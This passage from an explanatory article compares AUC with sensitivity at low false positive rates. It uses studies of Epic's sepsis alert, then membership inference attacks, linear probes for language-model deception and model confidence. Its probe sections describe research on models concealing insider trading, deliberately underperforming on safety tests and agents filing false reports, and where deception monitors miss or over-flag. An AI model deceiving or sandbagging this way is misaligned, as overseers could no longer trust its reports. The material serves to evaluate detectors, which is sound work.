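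Whether the alert is worth having depends on how many false alarms a hospital will accept for each case it finds. The alert causes 7.3 false alarms per case. If staff also checked the 31,484 patients without an alert, they would find the other 1,709 cases, with 17.4 false alarms for each. Alerting at a score of 6 is therefore better than checking everyone or no one only if the hospital would accept between 7.3 and 17.4 false alarms per case.

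Even that calculation is generous, because it counts all 843 cases as gains, although doctors had already given 660 of these patients antibiotics promptly. An alert might have helped only the other 183, so there were 37 other alerts for each of them.

Epic objected to the threshold of 6. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher one would give attending physicians and nurses fewer false alarms. But Epic itself recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). A higher threshold would have found fewer than a third of the cases, and changing the threshold would not change the AUC of 0.63.

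### What counts as sepsis

The two AUCs differ partly because Epic and the Michigan researchers labelled the positives differently. Epic used billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says that Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but that billing practices vary between hospitals and clinicians miss some cases of sepsis.

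Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the label matters. They ran the model's second version, which Epic released in 2022, in the background for 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. They then judged the same scores against three definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
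|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The range of 0.09 is larger than the 0.07 gap between Epic's lowest and highest figures. The hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3, but its AUC was not highest under that definition. Its AUPRC was highest for Sepsis-3, at 0.24 against 0.16 for SEP-1 and 0.11 for the surveillance definition, probably in part because Sepsis-3 labels the most patients as positive.

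Most of these labels also depend on what doctors did. Sepsis-3 requires antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid, so a patient whose sepsis everyone missed counts as a negative. If the model flags that patient, the analysis records a false alarm, even though an alert could have helped most in that case.

### Predictions made after treatment began

Kamran and colleagues examined the timing of the first version's predictions, using 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each stay they took the highest score before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier in two steps. The sensitivity and precision are for an alert score of 6.

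| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of the cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The model's inputs include antibiotics, so its score can rise because a doctor has already acted, which researchers call label leakage.

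An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. The precision was close to 4.9%, the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so a patient who set off the alert before doctors suspected sepsis was about as likely to develop it as a patient picked at random.

Leakage does not explain the whole fall. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of suspicion. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15 and the simple model's by 0.09, so having less information early in a stay may account for more than half of Epic's fall.

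The AUC of 0.87 can also be mistaken for a sensitivity. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, writes that the model "reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases". The model's sensitivity was 79% even with every prediction included.

### Patient mix at nine hospitals

The first version's AUC also varied widely between hospitals that applied the same formula. A research letter from 2023 compared nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters between them. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the figures for each hospital from the letter's authors:

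| Encounters with sepsis | 4.0% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 12.0% | 12.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The model had its lowest AUCs at the two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates. Across all nine hospitals, the correlation between sepsis rate and AUC is −0.80, but without those two it is only −0.21, so the trend depends mainly on them. The letter also reported lower AUCs at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

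Higher prevalence alone would not lower the AUC. But a hospital with more sepsis usually has sicker patients, and a very sick patient without sepsis can have the same fast pulse and abnormal blood tests as one with it. Patients without sepsis therefore score higher, and the model more often ranks one of them above a patient who has it.

Patel and colleagues combined these hospitals with the two Michigan studies and obtained an average AUC of 0.65, below Epic's reported range. The AUCs varied from 0.54 to 0.72, so the average is a poor prediction for any one hospital.

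The mix of patients also affects the AUC within a single health system. In 68% of visits in the Mass General Brigham data, the patient went home from the emergency department without being admitted. Only 0.3% of these patients had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition, and most were easy to rank below the true cases. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all visits. The patients who went home without sepsis raised the overall AUC, as the low-scoring honest payments did in the fraud example. The 0.89 is relevant to an alert that covers the whole hospital, but a ward team deciding which patients to watch needs the 0.75.

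### The second version

Epic replaced the original regression formula with a model that combines many decision trees and that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) reported these adoption figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (*JAMA Network Open*). They tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. They defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria and set each system's threshold so that the model detected 60% of cases.

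| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold | AUC per stay | Precision per stay | AUC per prediction, next 4 hours | Alerts per case, next 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 0.75 | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 0.82 | 60 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 0.86 | 24 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 0.86 | 43 |

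MetroHealth had the highest AUC per stay. Oregon had the second-lowest AUC but the highest precision, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different sensitivity even if both models ranked patients well.

The old version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and precision of 7% to 14% on the same patients. The new version was better at every site, but comparing its AUC of 0.82 at Michigan with the 0.63 from 2021 would not show by how much, because the definition of sepsis and the patients had also changed.

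Label leakage also seems to be a smaller problem. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues likewise report no significant loss of performance before doctors recognised sepsis, but for Sepsis-3, counting only predictions before the first lactate order reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that this cut-off also left a group in which sepsis was more common, so patient mix may explain part of the fall in AUC.

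The AUCs omit some of the patients who needed help soonest. On Epic's advice, hospitals ignore the new version's scores during the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where the figure was 30%, the threshold that found 60% of the remaining cases found only about 42% of all cases.

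### One score per stay or one per prediction

Most of these studies give each stay a single score, usually the highest before sepsis began. But a patient who stays four days receives nearly 400 scores, and nurses and doctors must respond to the scores as they arrive. A per-prediction analysis treats each score separately and counts it as positive if sepsis begins within a fixed time, such as the next four hours.

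The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose one patient develops sepsis eight hours after admission, with hourly scores of 40 for the first four hours and 10 for the next four. Another never develops sepsis and scores 15 every hour for eight hours. Per stay, the AUC is 1 because the first patient's highest score, 40, is above the second's, 15. Per prediction, the AUC is 0 because the 40s came too early to count as positives, and the four 10s that do count are lower than all twelve other scores.

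*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version of a sepsis model both per stay and per prediction, using 31,951 stays in three Boston-area hospitals. The AUC was 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction. At an alert score of 25, the model gave 6 false alerts for each true one when counted per stay, and 24 when counted per prediction.

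They argue that the analysis per stay is biased towards a high AUC. For patients with sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, so it ignored earlier false alarms in those patients. Patients with sepsis typically stayed nearly seven days, but those without it typically stayed under five hours, which gave the model few chances to give them a high score.

The four health systems' per-prediction AUCs were much higher, at 0.75 to 0.86. One likely reason is that the Boston hospitals used Epic's standard version without retraining it. Another is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and averaged the results. Both sepsis and high scores are most common soon after arrival, so an AUC that pools all hours partly measures how well the model separates early hours from late ones. The hourly method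 compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay, which is closer to a nurse's task of deciding which patient to see next.

The results also depend on the time window in which sepsis is counted. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied the model's first version in two Houston emergency departments, where 7,183 of 145,885 encounters had an alert. Sepsis followed the alert within six hours in 550 of those 7,183, a precision of 7.6%. Over the whole stay, 2,253 of the 7,183 involved sepsis, which raises precision to 31.4%. But in half of those 2,253, the alert came after sepsis had begun, so the higher figure overstates how often the alert gave advance warning.

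In the 2021 Michigan study, staff who checked a patient at every score of 6 or more would have made 109 checks for each case of sepsis in the next four hours, according to Patient Safety Solutions, a patient safety website. To reduce repeated alerts, hospitals often silence further ones for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence led to far fewer alerts, but precision stayed low. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same silence, the AUC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, because early false alarms suppressed later alerts that were closer to the onset of sepsis. This drop may overstate the harm of silencing alerts, since a doctor who has seen the first alert may keep watching the patient.

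### Effects on patients

An alert helps a patient only if it leads someone to act sooner. The first version's AUC of 0.47 before doctors suspected sepsis implied that it would rarely do so, whereas Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 suggested a useful warning. In a study by Burgin and colleagues that Kamran and colleagues cite, patients with sepsis received antibiotics no sooner when hospitals used the model, which fits the lower AUC.

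Dutta and colleagues describe another study of the first version, by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis were 44% lower after the alert began than before. They caution that this study identified sepsis from billing codes and that an alert can make staff diagnose more mild cases. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die, and an alert then adds 62 patients with mild cases who would have survived anyway. The odds of death fall from 20/80 to 20/142, which is also a 44% reduction, although the alert has saved no one.

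*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) avoids this problem by counting deaths among all inpatients. It covers 101,138 encounters in one health system, 14,254 of them in the four months after staff began to see the scores. Mortality in those months was 1.21%, compared with 1.82% predicted by a model trained on the earlier data. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted (43.5% against 47.0%), so the alert does not seem to have caused widespread overtreatment.

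The alert probably didn't cause the whole fall in mortality. Deaths were a third below the prediction, and sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the US, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis. Some other change, such as healthier patients or better care in general, probably accounts for much of the difference, and comparing two periods can't separate these effects from the alert's.

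## Language model detectors judged at low false positive rates

Sepsis affected a few in every hundred of the patients that the hospital alert scored. A detector that watches a language model may score a million outputs a day, of which perhaps one in ten thousand is bad. Such detectors take several forms:

- A deception probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and scores how likely the model is to be deceiving the user.
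- A membership inference attack scores how likely it is that a given text or image was in a model's training data.
- A model's stated confidence in an answer can serve as a detector of errors.

These detectors produce graded scores, and researchers often compare them by AUC. But someone has to read or block every flagged item. When nearly all items are harmless, even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections, so only the left edge of the ROC curve, where the false positive rate is very low, matters.

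### Two detectors and a million outputs

Take two invented detectors whose ROC curves consist of straight lines. A's curve passes through (0.01, 0.01) and (0.05, 0.90) on its way to the top right corner, and B's passes through (0.01, 0.60). By trapezoids, A has an AUC of 0.92 and B has 0.80. Now let each score a million outputs, of which 100 are bad:

| Detector and false positive rate | Bad outputs caught | False alarms | Outputs checked per bad one caught |
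|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1% | 1 | 9,999 | 10,000 |
| B at 1% | 60 | 9,999 | 168 |
| A at 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 557 |
| B at 5% | 62 | 49,995 | 812 |

A team that can check 10,000 outputs should use B, despite its much lower AUC, because with that many checks A does no better than picking outputs at random. About 98% of the area under A's curve comes from false positive rates above 5%, where the team would have to check at least 50,000 outputs. The curves cross at a false positive rate of about 3.7%, so a team with five times the staff should choose A.

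Even with B, only 0.6% of alarms are real. B's false positive rate would have to fall to 0.006% for half of its alarms to be real while it still caught 60 bad outputs.

The AUC guarantees very little at the left edge. If a detector has sensitivity s at false positive rate f, its curve can't rise above s before f or above 1 after it, so the AUC is at most f × s + (1 − f). Rearranging gives:

s ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC) / f

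At a false positive rate of 1%, an AUC of 0.995 guarantees a sensitivity of 50%. An AUC of 0.99 or less guarantees nothing.

### Membership inference

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) brought to this field the call to report sensitivity at a fixed low false positive rate, as security researchers already did in other areas. They argued that an attacker who can identify even a few people in a sensitive dataset with near certainty has breached those people's privacy, however little the attack reveals about everyone else. They considered an attack that does slightly better than guessing on everybody practically useless. Their example is an attack that identifies 0.1% of members perfectly and guesses at random on the rest. They put its AUC at about 51%, but the exact figure is 50.05%, even closer to chance.

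A simple existing attack guesses that an item was in a model's training data if the model's error on it is low. Against an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, with another 25,000 as non-members, the attack had a balanced accuracy of 60%. But only 48% of its guesses were right for the 1% of pictures with the lowest error, where it was most confident of membership. All its guesses were right for the 1% with the highest error, where it was most confident of non-membership. Like Provost and Fawcett's model Rb, it recognised negatives well and positives badly, and its sensitivity was no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%.

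The cause is that some pictures are easy for any model, whether or not it has seen them. Carlini and colleagues therefore trained many copies of the model, half with a given picture in the training data and half without. They fitted a bell curve to the copies' confidence in each group and asked which curve better matched the target model's confidence. The table compares this likelihood ratio attack with three earlier ones on the same kind of classifier:

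| Attack | Balanced accuracy | Sensitivity at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low error (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The three earlier attacks rank in exactly opposite orders by balanced accuracy and by sensitivity. Carlini and colleagues also object to AUC, because more than half of the area comes from false positive rates above 50%, which are no use to an attacker. They prefer the false positive rate to precision because it is usually unknown what share of the candidates are members.

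Researchers have since widely adopted their measure, but some use higher false positive rates. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports sensitivity at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1% alongside the AUC. *Gap-K%* (2026) and *EL-MIA* (2025) use 5%, fifty times the rate in the table above. At that rate, the best attack in *EL-MIA* on a 410-million-parameter model found 8.1% of members, against 5% for random guessing, with an AUC of 0.58.

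Some researchers still use AUC as their main measure. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to run the likelihood ratio attack on language models of up to a billion parameters. They chose AUC because sensitivity over a wide range of false positive rates is harder to display, but they also plotted sensitivity at several fixed rates. Under ordinary training conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7.

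Neither measure shows how well a detector works if the positives and negatives differ in ways unrelated to membership. One popular test used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the language model, found 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, avoided this problem by taking both classes from one shuffled training set, with members from before a fixed point in training and non-members from after it. With this design, none of the six attacks they tested had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

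One of the six, on the smallest model, had an AUC of 0.487 but a sensitivity of 2.5% at a 1% false positive rate, two and a half times what guessing would give. This could be a real signal at the left edge of the ROC curve that the AUC doesn't reflect, or it could be luck. If the test used 1,000 items per class, as the standard errors suggest, chance would produce such a result about once in 220 tries, and this was one of 30 combinations of attack and model. The advantage shrank on larger models.

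### Partial AUC

The partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve between two chosen false positive rates, usually zero and a low cut-off. McClish proposed it in 1989. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average sensitivity over that range. *LeakBoost* (2026), which describes another membership inference attack, treats partial AUC and sensitivity at low false positive rates as the primary measures and the full AUC as supplementary, on the grounds that a summary over a range is more stable than the value at a single point.

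The result depends on where the range ends:

| Cut-off | Average sensitivity, A | Average sensitivity, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.300 |
| 5% | 0.365 | 0.546 |
| 10% | 0.634 | 0.586 |

B leads until the cut-off reaches about 8%, and then A leads. Decision theory does not require the range to end at either 5% or 10%.

The choice between A and B depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With 9,999 harmless outputs for each bad one, neither detector is worth running if a miss is less than 167 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is between 167 and 1,333 times as bad, B at a 1% false positive rate is best. Above 1,333, A at a 5% false positive rate is best, because the 30 additional bad outputs it catches per million outputs outweigh the 39,996 additional false alarms.

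Sensitivity at a false positive rate of exactly 1% is open to the same objection, since the 1% is usually a convention too. The choice of rate is better justified when it is based on how many items staff can check.

### Linear probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a logistic regression probe on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each training pair contained the same true statement, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They cut off the end of each statement so the probe would learn from the model's apparent intent rather than from the truth of the words.

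They then tested the probe on much more complex cases, including a model that concealed insider trading, one that deliberately underperformed on safety tests (sandbagging), and role-playing characters with a reason to lie. The AUCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

That 1% holds only for traffic that resembles the chat data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which probes of this kind often flagged fiction and harmless role-play. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues also retested the method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with ten deception datasets. The AUC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across datasets. The wording of the training instructions explained 71% of the variation in AUC between probes. Choosing the best wording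 for each dataset with hindsight raised the mean to 0.797, so a team looking for a known kind of deception can probably do better than one that wants a general lie detector.

Probes also transferred poorly in other tests on smaller models. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on the role-playing data. It had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.71 on two insider trading datasets and 0.61 on sandbagging. Probes trained on each of those datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the model's activations contained the information, but the role-playing probe had learned to detect something else.

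Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested seven kinds of probe on a model with 24 billion parameters, and the usual logistic probe averaged an AUC of 0.47. In one case, where the model gave false answers under harmful requests, the probe caught 76% of the lies but had an AUC of 0.31. If an ROC curve reaches a sensitivity of 0.76 at false positive rate f, its AUC is at least 0.76 × (1 − f), so this probe must have flagged at least 59% of the honest answers. Moustafa and colleagues accept that a working lie detector would need a strict limit on false positives, but leave that to future work.

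Bajwa and Poesio (2026) report both measures in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. On the role-playing data, their best probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.706 and caught 7.8% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, on a model almost nine times as large, had an AUC of 0.964 on the same data. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the gap in AUC.

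They also trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for urgent safety advice. The table gives results on new examples like those in the training data and on real conversations from another source. "Caught" is the sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate.

| Probe | AUC, same kind | Caught | AUC, real conversations | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means, all words | 0.962 | 39.8% | 0.737 | 2.3% |
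| Logistic regression, last word | 0.968 | 68.4% | 0.686 | 5.5% |
| Logistic regression, all words | 0.993 | 86.2% | 0.774 | 5.1% |
| Logistic regression, learned weights | 0.996 | 94.4% | 0.755 | 7.3% |

The top two probes have almost the same AUC on familiar items, but at a low false positive rate one detects 40% of the positives and the other 68%. On real conversations, the probe with the lowest AUC detects more than twice as many positives as the probe in the top row. The drop from familiar to unfamiliar material is also much larger when measured at a low false positive rate. For the probe in the last row, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.755, while the share of positives detected fell from 94% to 7%.

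The newest test used agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, had agents do everyday jobs such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, under pressures such as a notice from someone in authority. Another language model compared each agent's report with the record of what it had done. Zhang and colleagues then replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activity. They tested a probe for outright false claims on 37 deceptive transcripts and 295 others:

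| False positive rate per harmless turn | False claims caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

The AUC was 0.979. Detector A shows the same pattern in real data, with a high AUC, a poor result at a 1% false positive rate and an excellent one at 5%.

In the table, the false alarm rate is per turn and the detection rate is per transcript. Transcripts averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms struck 1% of turns at random, about 15% of honest transcripts would contain one. The AUC of 0.979 rules this out if it compares whole transcripts. At the 1% threshold, 30 of the 37 deceptive transcripts go unflagged, and every flagged honest transcript scores higher than all 30. The AUC therefore allows at most 2.6% of honest transcripts to be flagged at that threshold, so the false alarms must cluster in a few transcripts or occur less often in this test set.

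### How many harmless items a test needs

The uncertainty of an AUC depends mostly on the size of the smaller class, which for the bank's fraud model was the ten frauds. Measuring a low false positive rate also requires many negatives, because only the few highest-scoring ones determine it.

One of Bajwa and Poesio's test sets has 27 honest answers, so a false positive rate measured on it cannot fall between zero and 1/27, or 3.7%. They therefore do not report sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate for test sets with fewer than 100 negatives, even though one probe has an AUC of 0.992 on the 27-answer set. Their role-playing data have 371 honest answers, so a 1% false positive rate corresponds to three or four of them. If a detector flags 3 of the 371, the 95% confidence interval for its true false positive rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.4%. Over that range, detector A's sensitivity would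 rise from almost zero to 32%.

If a detector flags none of N harmless items, its true false positive rate is probably below 3/N. Estimating the rate takes more data, and even with ten false alarms, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the estimated rate to nearly twice it.

| False positive rate | Harmless items needed to expect ten false alarms | Harmless items, none flagged, to show the rate is lower |
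|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 30,000 |

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* uses 10,000 non-members, just enough for its 0.1% false positive rate. Carlini and colleagues report sensitivity at 0.001% as well as 0.1%. With their 25,000 non-member pictures, a rate of 0.001% allows only a quarter of a false alarm per run, or two and a half over their ten runs, so the figures at that rate are much less certain than those at 0.1%. Hayes and colleagues warn that small differences between training runs can flip the classification of a few items, which has a large effect at such low rates.

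The number of positives still limits how precisely sensitivity can be estimated. The 18.9% in the agent test is 7 transcripts out of 37, with a confidence interval from about 9% to 34%.

Harmless outputs are easy to collect because almost all ordinary traffic is harmless. If 100 in a million outputs are harmful, treating all traffic as harmless can raise the estimated false positive rate by no more than 0.01 percentage points. An error of that size hardly matters at a rate of 1%, but it could exceed the 0.006% rate that detector B needed.

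### A model's confidence in its own answers

A system might act on a model's answer when the model reports high confidence and pass the question to a person when it reports low confidence. This works only if correct answers tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones, and AUC measures how often they do. Good calibration is not enough, because a model that guesses between two options and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but gives correct and wrong answers the same score.

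In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to write two solutions to each problem, choose the better one and state a confidence from 0 to 100. Three other language models voted on which solution was better. This is a two-alternative forced choice like the ones in the hearing experiments, so the share of right choices resembles an AUC, although both solutions in a pair answer the same problem.

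The results for two small models show how the two qualities part:

| Model | Right choices | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| JiuZhang3.0-7B | 51.6% | 0.209 |
| s1.1-7B | 62.2% | 0.285 |

JiuZhang3.0-7B was the best calibrated model, but its confidence was hardly better than chance at identifying its better answer. A developer who chose by calibration would pick the model whose confidence is less useful for deciding when to ask a person. Recalibration on fresh data could reduce s1.1-7B's error, but it would not help JiuZhang3.0-7B identify its better answer, just as recalibration left ADNEX's AUC unchanged.

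Over 17,420 predictions, average confidence was only 0.005 higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones, and in 21 of 52 combinations of model and dataset it was lower for correct ones. If the confidences in each group followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10, the 0.005 gap would give an AUC of 0.51.

These figures probably understate the models' ability somewhat. All three judges agreed in only 53% to 75% of cases, and errors in the reference labels pull the share of correct choices towards 50%. Eleven of the 13 models are also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all 13 are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

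Woo and colleagues propose counting the types of question on which a model is both accurate and well calibrated. On this measure, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored about eleven times as high as JiuZhang3.0-7B, although its overall calibration was worse. The score averages over many limits for accuracy and calibration error, so, like the partial AUC, it depends on a range that a user may not need.
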